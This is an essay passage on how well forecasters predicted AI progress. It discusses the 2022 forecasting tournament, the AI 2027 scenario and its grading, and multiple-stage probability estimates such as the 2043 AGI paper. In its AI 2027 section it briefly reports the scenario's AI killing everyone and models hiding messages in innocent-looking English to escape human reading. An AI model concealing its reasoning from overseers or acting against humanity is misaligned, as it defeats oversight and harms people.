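The Forecasting Research Institute has scored many more forecasts than Levy collected. Between June and October 2022 it ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them specialists and others superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

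One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The tournament also asked how well AI would do on three benchmarks, or standard tests: MATH, which consists of competition problems, MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and QuALITY, which tests the comprehension of long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened:

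| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were linked, because faster progress in language models would improve all four results. A superforecaster with these probabilities would have given all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000 if they were independent, but the chance could be as high as 2.3% if they were as closely linked as possible. The results are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Luck may also have contributed to the olympiad result, since some observers thought that year's problems were unusually easy.

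The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution does not explain the pattern well. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

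Ease of imagining could explain errors in both directions. A machine that filters carbon dioxide out of the air is easy to picture, while in 2022 it was much less obvious how a computer would write an olympiad proof. But the forecasters could have made the same errors by misjudging investment, even if they pictured both technologies equally well. Investors put a lot of money into language models, whereas companies that capture carbon have few natural customers for their product.

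People who know more routes to a result may not forecast it earlier. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists gave the AI results higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, as we would expect if the specialists could think of more ways to achieve them. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in earlier contests, which the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021, forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and AI experts underestimated it even more. In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, AI Impacts' survey participants also thought that a machine able to write a school history essay was years away.

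### Forecasts that follow an old trend

Relying on past rates is usually sensible, though it would make forecasts late whenever progress speeds up. Across the 38 questions of the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat extending the trend.

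A newer panel, which the Institute surveys repeatedly, shows signs of the same habit. In April and May 2026 the Institute asked it to forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that the best system completes 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median specialist expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

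The figure would have to double roughly every seven months to rise from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 by the end of December. METR had found about the same rate for a similar measure from 2019 to 2025, and a faster rate since 2024. Forecasters could have reached this answer by extending the long trend, without imagining anything, although we don't know that they did.

The panel's largest reported miss was a difference of only three problems. In late 2025 the median specialist expected the best system to solve 14% of the problems in the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median specialist is substantially underestimating progress. But a reader commenting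 on that post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the specialists had in effect predicted two solutions and GPT-5.2 found five. Earlier systems had solved only one problem each, but three different problems between them.

Another group of forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer use, they forecast 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. The accurate FrontierMath forecast is some evidence against the idea that people generally cannot imagine how AI will improve, though the forecasters may have got it right by extending a trend.

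### How to detect a missing route

Researchers could test whether forecasters failed to imagine a route. Before the outcome is known, they could ask forecasters to list every route they can think of and to give a probability to each one and to "some other way". Once the technology arrives, researchers can check whether the route that worked was on the list. If it was listed with a low probability, as Deep Blue's deep search would have been on Hyatt's list, the forecaster misjudged it. If it was missing but the forecaster had given "some other way" a large share of the probability, leaving it out did no harm.

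Even if a forecaster left out the route that eventually worked and gave almost no weight to "some other way", the researchers would still have to compare that forecaster with people who listed the route but were equally cautious and well informed. They could measure caution by how late each person's forecasts were for other technologies, and information by asking about the current state of the field. They should also check whether extending an old trend would have given the same late date. If people who missed the route gave later dates even then, failure to imagine it would be a good explanation.

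An experiment could go further by telling some forecasters, chosen at random, about the route. Their dates should become earlier, but this could happen because reading about almost any scenario may make an outcome seem more likely, as it did for the forecasters in Istanbul. A third group should therefore read an equally detailed account of a route with little evidence behind it. If both accounts made the dates earlier by the same amount, the detail would be responsible. If only the account of the promising route made them earlier, and the new dates proved more accurate, the original dates had probably been too late because the forecasters had not thought of that route.

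The olympiad would have been a good case for such a test. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, its system wrote proofs in ordinary language, without tools or internet access. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports OpenAI's claim that the system was not built specially for the olympiad and used only general-purpose techniques. Someone in 2022 might have pictured only a specialised program that wrote proofs in a formal computer language, and so given gold by 2025 a very low probability. The olympiad forecasts would support the idea that forecasters failed to imagine a route to gold if the participants who expected gold soonest had also thought a general language model might win it.

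## AI 2027: a forecast written as a story

The forecasters of 2022 had to imagine for themselves how AI could win an olympiad medal. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave its readers a route to superhuman AI, described almost month by month. When it appeared in April 2025, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called it "a detailed fictional scenario".

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who left because he thought the company was acting recklessly. He wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their material to make it more engaging.

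The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its AI systems to speed up work on the next. In mid-2025 AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they make OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. China begins to centralise its AI research in mid-2026, and in February 2027 its spies steal a model called Agent-2. The next month OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. It runs 200,000 copies, but bottlenecks elsewhere in the research limit progress on algorithms to four times the speed without AI. During 2027 the systems overtake people at every task.

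The story then splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. In one of them, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian.

The story is based on separate forecasts of computing power, coding ability and other quantities. For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended existing trends. From 2027 they expected AI to speed up AI research, which is much harder to predict. They wrote that the last stage, from research engineer to superhuman at everything, could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. FutureSearch's *AI 2027* describes how the forecasting company co-wrote the forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive, and gave less probability to an early date than Kokotajlo's team did.

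### The year in the title

The team considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. The most likely year and the median can be years apart when a forecast has a long tail. For example, a forecaster might give a superhuman coder a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spread the rest over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. This forecaster thinks there is a 77% chance that no superhuman coder will arrive by the end of 2027.

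In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. He had got December 2028 from the team's model, but added time for problems the model might have missed.

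Many readers seem to have taken the title as the forecast. *My AI Predictions for 2027* argued that the scenario was far too fast. A reply from the team's side pointed out that they also expected these events after 2027, and asked for the critic's own median. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website explaining the difference "to prevent misunderstandings". A reader who came away expecting superhuman AI in 2027 may therefore have taken that date directly from the title, or anchored on it, without finding the story especially easy to imagine.

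### A story as an argument

In a 2008 chapter on judging global risks, Yudkowsky warned that adding a detail can make a story more plausible, although it must make the story less probable. The Istanbul forecasters mistook plausibility for probability in this way. Yudkowsky also noticed that the format pushes futurists towards single stories. Humanity could go extinct through any of several causes, including one nobody has foreseen, but a list of alternatives makes "an awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy".

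Yudkowsky thought the error could run in either direction. A detailed explanation of how a United Nations commission will control a dangerous technology may make people feel safer than they should, because the failure of any one part of the plan could be fatal. Details can also lead people to prepare for the wrong thing. He suspected that people would pay more for diplomacy to prevent a Chinese attack with nanotechnology than for a defence against such an attack from anywhere.

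Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, is the scenario's best-known critic. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he repeats his earlier verdict that the scenario is "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He allows that the future could go exactly as described, but says there is a "vastly higher probability" that it won't. He also argues that outsiders "with science fiction chops" draw attention away from the flaws in the AI companies' own claims, and so help those companies raise money.

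Marcus is right that the whole story is unlikely to come true, but that doesn't make its main forecast unlikely. If the plot had ten turns, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of the whole plot would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If four of those turns were enough to produce a superhuman coder, the chance of one would be at least 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and any other route to it would raise that figure. For instance, OpenBrain could still automate its programming if China failed to steal the model.

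The team makes some of these alternatives explicit. In the story, OpenBrain lets its models think in strings of numbers that people can't read, instead of in English. In a box beside the text, the team writes that if this doesn't happen, models might think in an artificial language or learn to hide messages in innocent-looking English, with much the same consequences for the plot. The team adds that the first systems to automate AI research might still think in mostly honest English, which would make the story importantly different and more optimistic. Readers who don't open the box see only the one route described in the main text.

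If the scenario persuades people more than it should, ease of imagining is only one possible reason. Alexander's prose makes the scenario more vivid, though the evidence that vividness changes judgements is weak. The team's credentials may also persuade people, just as people may overlook the branches missing from a fault tree when they trust the expert who drew it. Some readers will also have changed their minds because of the trends and calculations, as they should if the evidence is good.

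### Why write only one future?

In an interview with AXRP, Lifland accepts that vague claims are more likely to be true, but he also sees value in working through specific events, even when any particular sequence is improbable. The team aimed for the most plausible story they could write at that level of detail. On the website, they call it "one of many possible futures", compare the exercise to US military war games about a conflict over Taiwan, and promise prizes for the best alternative scenarios. In his launch note, posted as AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote that the team was highly uncertain but hoped the story would "rhyme with reality".

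The team gives two main reasons for writing in detail. People who have to work out what happens next may notice connections they would otherwise miss, and may find that a possibility is more or less likely than they thought. Specific claims with dates also let others check years later who was right. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a shorter scenario in which he correctly predicted American controls on the export of AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, though he also made mistakes.

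The first reason may also apply to the writers themselves. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and wrote the story period by period, then scrapped it and started again. Tetlock's experts worked through detailed futures in a similar way and ended up with probabilities that added up to more than 100%. If writing the scenario had affected Kokotajlo in that way, his median date might have moved earlier as the story grew more detailed, but it moved later by a year. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, though he may have changed his mind for unrelated reasons, and his median might have been even later if he had never written the story.

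The second reason supports publishing dates, but it leaves open how the story affects people who read it before those dates arrive. A printed warning may not help them much. Yudkowsky describes an experiment on hindsight bias, a related error, in which people judged a city's failure to guard against a flood. Of those given only the facts the city knew beforehand, 24% thought the flood likely enough to require precautions. Of those also told that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent, as did 56% of another group who were told to ignore their hindsight. Hindsight is not the same as ease of imagining, but the result is a reason to doubt that the word "uncertain" protects readers from a persuasive story.

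### Is the timeline model any good?

Other critics object to the forecast's calculations. If they are right, its dates are too early whether or not the story sways readers.

The forecast depends heavily on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, which, according to the scenario's website, had doubled every four months since 2024. At that rate, the length would double about six times between April 2025 and March 2027, a 64-fold increase. A system that could do an hour's work at the start could then do 64 hours' work, or eight working days. But the team forecasts that AI will complete tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. That would require the doublings to keep getting faster, and experts disagree strongly about whether they will.

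In July 2025 the team reported changes to its model that pushed back the median forecast for the superhuman coder by about 18 months. That December they replaced a graph because they had drawn its curve incorrectly. Antena 3 quotes Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, as saying that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like AI 2027 to come true, and that the inertia of the real world will delay complete social change.

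In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasters have relied too heavily on tests that favour tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, whereas real work is messier. He uses data on how people at OpenAI and Google work with AI. From June to October 2026, the length of the real tasks that AI could complete for OpenAI's staff with 80% success grew far more slowly than in the scenario. Naam still calls some of these forecasters' predictions "stunningly accurate", and blames a lack of real data for the errors in the rest.

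### Marking the forecast

In February 2026 the team compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on course. These are some of the results:

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
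| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, at the late-2025 rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

SWE-bench Verified tests how well AI systems fix faults in real software. The best score was 72% when the team made its forecast. The team expected it to rise by 13 percentage points, but it rose by 2.5, about a fifth of the predicted pace. On METR's measure, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the team had published by mistake, which readers saw in April 2025.

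The 65% is an average over categories such as revenue and computing power. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The team preferred the category average because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and it did not want those to dominate the result. The team graded its own predictions, and some of the qualitative ones that it counted as successes were easy. It admits that one passage, about companies writing rules for their models' behaviour, was already true when it was published.

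By July 2026 the team had raised its estimate to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at roughly 70 to 90%. Progress may have sped up, but the August figure is not directly comparable with February's because it leaves out some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been among the worst misses.

Kokotajlo uses the pace to revise his dates. If the scenario puts an event 24 months after publication and progress runs at two-thirds of the predicted speed, the event should come after 36 months. This is sensible as long as events roughly follow the story. Kokotajlo does check whether they are diverging from it, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found one place where they seemed to be. China had apparently not merged its AI projects or made computing power a national priority, both of which it does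 in the story's mid-2026 chapter. A percentage of the scenario's speed can't capture that difference. Someone who compares the world with a single detailed story may come to see every departure from it as a delay.

### Dates that moved both ways

The team's medians moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. In January 2026 newspapers reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s, and superintelligence around 2034. Marcus declared the scenario "postponed". Then the dates began to come forward:

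| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival had previously been late 2029. A superhuman AI researcher has to be more capable, enough that the company would prefer it, working alone, to a team of the best human researchers without AI.

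The November change followed a report by METR on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of the original scenario. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

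Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. The team therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and in these the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This method treats METR's uncertain estimate as correct and selects futures in which AI research was already accelerating quickly, so an error in the estimate could change the date substantially. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team published in a hurry and said the modelling might contain mistakes, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

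Others drew weaker conclusions from the same news. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome. Naam's data point in the opposite direction from METR's report, but they come from OpenAI and Google. He made little use of Anthropic's data because the company had not released enough detail. He also measured the length of tasks, whereas METR estimated the speed of research.

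These changes are hard to attribute to ease of imagining. The story stayed on the website throughout and was as easy to picture in January as in November, while the forecasters' medians moved by years in response to new measurements. A constant bias could still have made all their dates too early, but it would not explain why the dates moved.

### What the grades leave open about readers

The charge against the story is that it raises readers' probabilities more than its evidence justifies, and whether the forecast comes true cannot settle that. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a superhuman coder will arrive by the end of 2027. The evidence in the scenario justifies raising this to 20%, but the reader finds the story so easy to picture that they go to 40%. If the coder arrives on time, 40% will look like the better estimate, even though 20 of those percentage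 points came from the storytelling. Carroll's students were lucky in the same way when they imagined Carter winning and he won. If the coder is late, that won't show that the story misled anyone, because a reader who had stopped at 20% also thought it would probably be late.

Marcus says influential people took the scenario seriously, including Vice President JD Vance, and reports that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry when the forecast dates moved later. This is evidence that the scenario reached policymakers, and perhaps that some of them mistook the year in the title for the median forecast. It doesn't show what they would have believed if they had read the same evidence in a dull report.

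An experimenter could test whether the narrative form raises readers' probability estimates by giving some people the story and others a plain table of the same forecasts, dates and supporting data. Both versions would carry the same authors' names and have no year in the title. If the story's readers gave higher probabilities, the narrative form would be responsible. To separate ease of imagining from vividness, a third group could read the same sequence of events in flat prose. All the groups would also judge some futures that contradict the scenario. Readers who have learned something from it should give those futures lower probabilities, while readers who were merely swayed by the story may not.

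Such an experiment would still not show whether the story made readers less accurate. The superforecasters and specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament mostly underestimated AI progress, so a reader who shared their caution could have become more accurate by believing a story too readily.

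## Breaking a forecast into steps and considering other outcomes

In 2009, a web tool called The Uncertain Future let people work out a range of futures from their own probabilities, whereas the much later *AI 2027* described one future in detail. The Singularity Institute, a research group that later became MIRI, had developed most of the tool the previous summer. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) cited Tversky and Kahneman (1983) to argue that even experts are overconfident in specific scenarios they can easily visualise. They thought policymakers who rely on such scenarios neglect all other possible outcomes.

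The tool's opening page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, divides a forecast of human-level AI into four questions: whether it is possible in principle, how long it will take if nothing disrupts research, what happens if a catastrophe interrupts the work, and what happens if people speed it up by finding ways to boost human intelligence.

For AI that copies the brain, the tool used a formula that one of its technical notes, *A5 Math*, sets out:

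P(brain-like AI by year t) = P(possible in principle) × P(enough hardware by t) × P(enough knowledge of the brain by t)

Users estimated how long computing would keep getting cheaper, how much the best-funded project could spend, and how much computing a model of the brain would need, giving each answer as a spread of values. The tool used these answers to calculate the hardware probability, which is the chance that the project could afford enough computing. For example, if the model needs 10¹⁹ operations per second and the project has $1 billion, the hardware is ready once a dollar buys 10¹⁰ operations per second.

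Users drew a single curve for AI designed without copying the brain. According to *A6 Math*, the tool treated the two routes as independent and combined them:

P(either) = P(brain-like) + P(other) − P(brain-like) × P(other)

Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI is possible, and thinks there is an 80% chance of enough hardware and a 40% chance of enough knowledge by 2050. Multiplying these gives brain-like AI a 28.8% chance by then. If the person also gives other kinds of AI a 40% chance, the total rises to 57.3%. Someone who had pictured only brain-like AI would have stopped at 28.8%.

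Rayhawk and colleagues reported that, for many users of the tool, the future they considered most likely turned out to have less than half of the total probability. This may have made them less confident in a single story, but Rayhawk and colleagues gave no evidence that the tool made forecasts more accurate.

A user still has to imagine when neuroscientists will know enough, so ease of imagining can affect that answer too. The Uncertain Future also offered ready-made curves based on experts' claims. Clicking Markram's name loaded a curve centred on 2018, which gave a 98% chance of enough brain knowledge by 2050. Markram had based his date on computing power, but the site used it to estimate when neuroscientists would know enough about the brain. The site's *Frequently Asked Questions* warned users about anchoring on suggested values.

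The same page acknowledges that the inputs are not really independent. If an emulation has to copy very fine detail, it will need both more hardware and more knowledge, so the two will tend to be late together. The page's best argument for estimating each step separately is that it gives people a second estimate. If someone's answers imply 57% but they would have said 20% if asked directly, they learn that at least one figure is wrong.

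### Ten steps to 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used the same kind of multiplication to argue that AI will almost certainly not transform the economy within 20 years. They wrote the paper for a contest on artificial general intelligence (AGI) run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean $25 an hour or less, with the systems already in use on a large scale. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

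Here are the paper's ten steps, with a running product added:

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
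| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The final figure is one chance in 250. The lowest number in the table, 16%, has the longest argument behind it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expect at most a hundredfold improvement within 15 years. To close the remaining gap of about a thousandfold, AI would have to use far less computation than a brain does. They think this is possible but not likely, and reach 16% by combining their uncertainty about software and hardware.

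Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The steps would need an average probability (geometric mean) of about 79% for the product to reach 10%, and about 92% for it to reach 45%. The average in their forecast is 58%. Raising every step by ten percentage points, capped at 100%, increases the result from 0.4% to 2.3%. A forecaster who is slightly too pessimistic about every step will therefore be badly wrong about the total, though here even 2.3% is well below the judges' range.

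### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which makes 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method would then have given him 0.5², or 25%, while prediction markets gave him 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, uses this case to explain how someone can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

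The multiplication itself is sound. For three steps A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the upright line means "given". The difficulty is in estimating the later terms, because a person has to imagine that the earlier steps have already succeeded and ask what else would then be true.

Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump's support was solid, in which case he had a 90% chance at each stage, and an 80% chance that it was flimsy, in which case he had a 40% chance at each. Any single stage looks like a coin toss in advance, since (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.5. But the chance of passing all six is

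(0.2 × 0.9⁶) + (0.8 × 0.4⁶) = 0.11

or 11%, seven times Silver's product. After four successes his support is probably solid, and the chance of passing the last two stages is 72%, close to what the markets said. These figures are invented to show the size of the effect. Silver's mistake, if he made one, was to keep saying 50% at stages Trump could reach only by doing much better than Silver expected.

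Yudkowsky adds that people's probabilities tend to drift towards the middle, so every extra step lowers the combined probability. If a step has a 60% chance and we divide it into three parts, each part should get about 84%. Someone who finds 84% overconfident and gives each part 70% ends up with 34% for the whole step. He recommends never using the method.

I think that goes too far. Silver's case is famous because the unlikely candidate won, and *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that a low figure may have been reasonable in August. Someone who has pictured a smooth path to emulation probably makes the opposite mistake and doesn't lower the total enough, so multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a useful correction. Nobody can say which error is generally larger without scoring many forecasts made both ways.

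Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the fallacy and argue that they avoided it. They gave chips and power a 46% chance, much higher than they would have without assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded, because people would build factories far faster if AGI were nearly affordable. They also raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation in that case, since a country that saw a rival invent AGI might lash out. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them agreed that several factors were "massively correlated" and said the conditional estimates allowed for this.

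The order of the steps causes a subtler problem. If cheap AGI, good robots and enough chips all exist by 2043, a war could derail hardly anything. The last five probabilities make sense only if the first five assume no derailments. According to a footnote in the paper, another order might suit some steps better. For example, chip production might be judged on the assumption that nothing has gone wrong. If the first five figures already allow for wars and regulation, the last five count those dangers twice, and the final probability should be 1.1%.

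In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a critic called the estimate "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it required too many things to go right together. The critic compared it to a sum of five random quantities. For example, a student who takes five exams and has a 50% chance of beating her usual mark in each also has about a 50% chance of beating her usual total, not 0.5⁵, or 3%, because a very good result in one exam can make up for a poor one in another. Similarly, very efficient software could make up for expensive chips.

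Sanders replied that they had not made that mistake, and the critic conceded that the 16% step does let good software compensate for poor hardware. The critic still wanted to know what that left for the first two steps to measure. Sanders said the 60% was the chance of having algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. That definition overlaps somewhat with the third step, which is also about "realistic" computing.

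### Other routes and other obstacles

In *Technology Forecasting*, the writer Gwern argues more generally against long lists of requirements. A technology fails only if every way of achieving it fails, but a critic usually shows only that one way is blocked. In the age of vacuum tubes, someone who knew that the tubes would soon stop shrinking could have wrongly concluded that computers would stay enormous, but engineers switched to transistors. The Manhattan Project pursued several very difficult methods of making bomb material in parallel because it needed only one to work.

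This could make a large difference to the 2043 estimate. Suppose that whenever one of the first five steps fails, there is a 50% chance that engineers find a way round it. The 60% for algorithms becomes 80%, the 40% for learning becomes 70%, and so on, and the final product rises from 0.4% to 7.2%. Adding one complete and independent route with a 5% chance of success would instead raise it from 0.4% to 5.4%. A 50% chance of a way round the learning step alone would raise it only to 0.7%.

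Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would say that this counts the alternative routes twice, because they deliberately described their steps in general terms, so that "researchers invent the algorithms" covers any algorithms that work. They admit to one narrow assumption, that AGI will run on ordinary transistors, and defend it at length. Whether a step is required also depends on what is being forecast. Brain emulation requires someone to find out how a brain's cells behave, but people could build human-level AI without knowing this. The 2043 question sets a price, a date and a range of tasks that includes physical work, which rules out many routes that would lead to AGI under a looser definition.

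Gwern accepts that lists of requirements are sometimes the right tool. They are useful when the laws of physics rule something out, whatever method is tried, or when a project depends on a step with few alternatives. His example of the second case is breeding human embryos over many generations in a laboratory, which depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm. He thinks writing a whole genome from scratch is more likely to come first, because chemists have many methods to try. Emulation may have a similar bottleneck in working out a cell's behaviour from a scan.

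Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' reply is strongest on obstacles. They cite Gwern's essay and agree that it is a mistake to assume no path exists because one cannot imagine it. But they compare a technology to a foggy forest in which boulders block some of the paths. A path that looks clear from the edge may be blocked further in, and even an open one may take too long. They mention hydrogen cars, drone delivery and moon bases, all of which experts expected too soon. OpenWorm's leaders had hoped to succeed by 2014, or by 2020 at the latest.

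They also list 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when self-driving cars would arrive. They mark 27 as overoptimistic and four as undecided, but note that some of the predictions would count as correct if testing and pilot taxi services qualified. The list is also not a random sample, since a company that promises a driverless car in three years gets more attention than an engineer who says it will take thirty.

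*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns against overcorrecting by listing as many routes as possible. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. A forecaster who finds 2% too extreme and gives each route 5% will say 40%. The same reluctance to use probabilities near 0 or 1 makes a technology look too unlikely when someone lists the steps it requires, and too likely when someone lists alternative routes to it. Tetlock's experts may have done something similar in their scenario exercises.

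### Thinking of another outcome

A forecaster can also imagine a different outcome without working through the steps. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that people judged evidence less one-sidedly when asked to consider the opposite possibility. In 1995 Edward Hirt and Keith Markman tested whether the alternative had to be the opposite. They asked some people to explain one hypothetical outcome of an event, and others to explain two. Explaining a single outcome made it seem more likely, as in earlier research. People who also explained a second outcome showed less of this bias, even when the second was not the opposite of the first. They seemed to consider further possibilities without being asked.

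The second outcome had to be plausible, however, which may be why students mostly disregarded the worst cases they wrote for their assignments. A forecaster who expects emulation in 2050 will probably get little from imagining that civilisation collapses first. It should be more useful to imagine that the scanning works but nobody can turn the scans into a model.

In 2004 Hirt, Markman and Frank Kardes reported that the benefit could carry over to unrelated judgements. People who had thought of alternatives in one domain were less biased in another, but only if the alternatives came easily and they had little need for structure, meaning order and certainty.

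Asking for too many alternatives may make things worse. In a 2002 experiment, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and think of ways it could have ended differently. Those asked for ten ways found the actual outcome more inevitable than those asked for two. They apparently took the difficulty of thinking of ten as a sign that the war could hardly have ended differently. Sanna and Schwarz's exam study had a similar result.

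These findings rest on the same idea about felt difficulty that two large repetitions of the assertiveness experiment failed to support, so the danger may be smaller than it looks. A panel can easily avoid it anyway by asking each member for two or three alternatives and pooling them, which produces a long list without anyone having to struggle to think of a tenth. None of these experiments tested predictions of when a technology would arrive. They show that considering alternatives can reduce a bias in judgement, which is not quite the same as making forecasts more accurate.

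### Advice to forecasting panels

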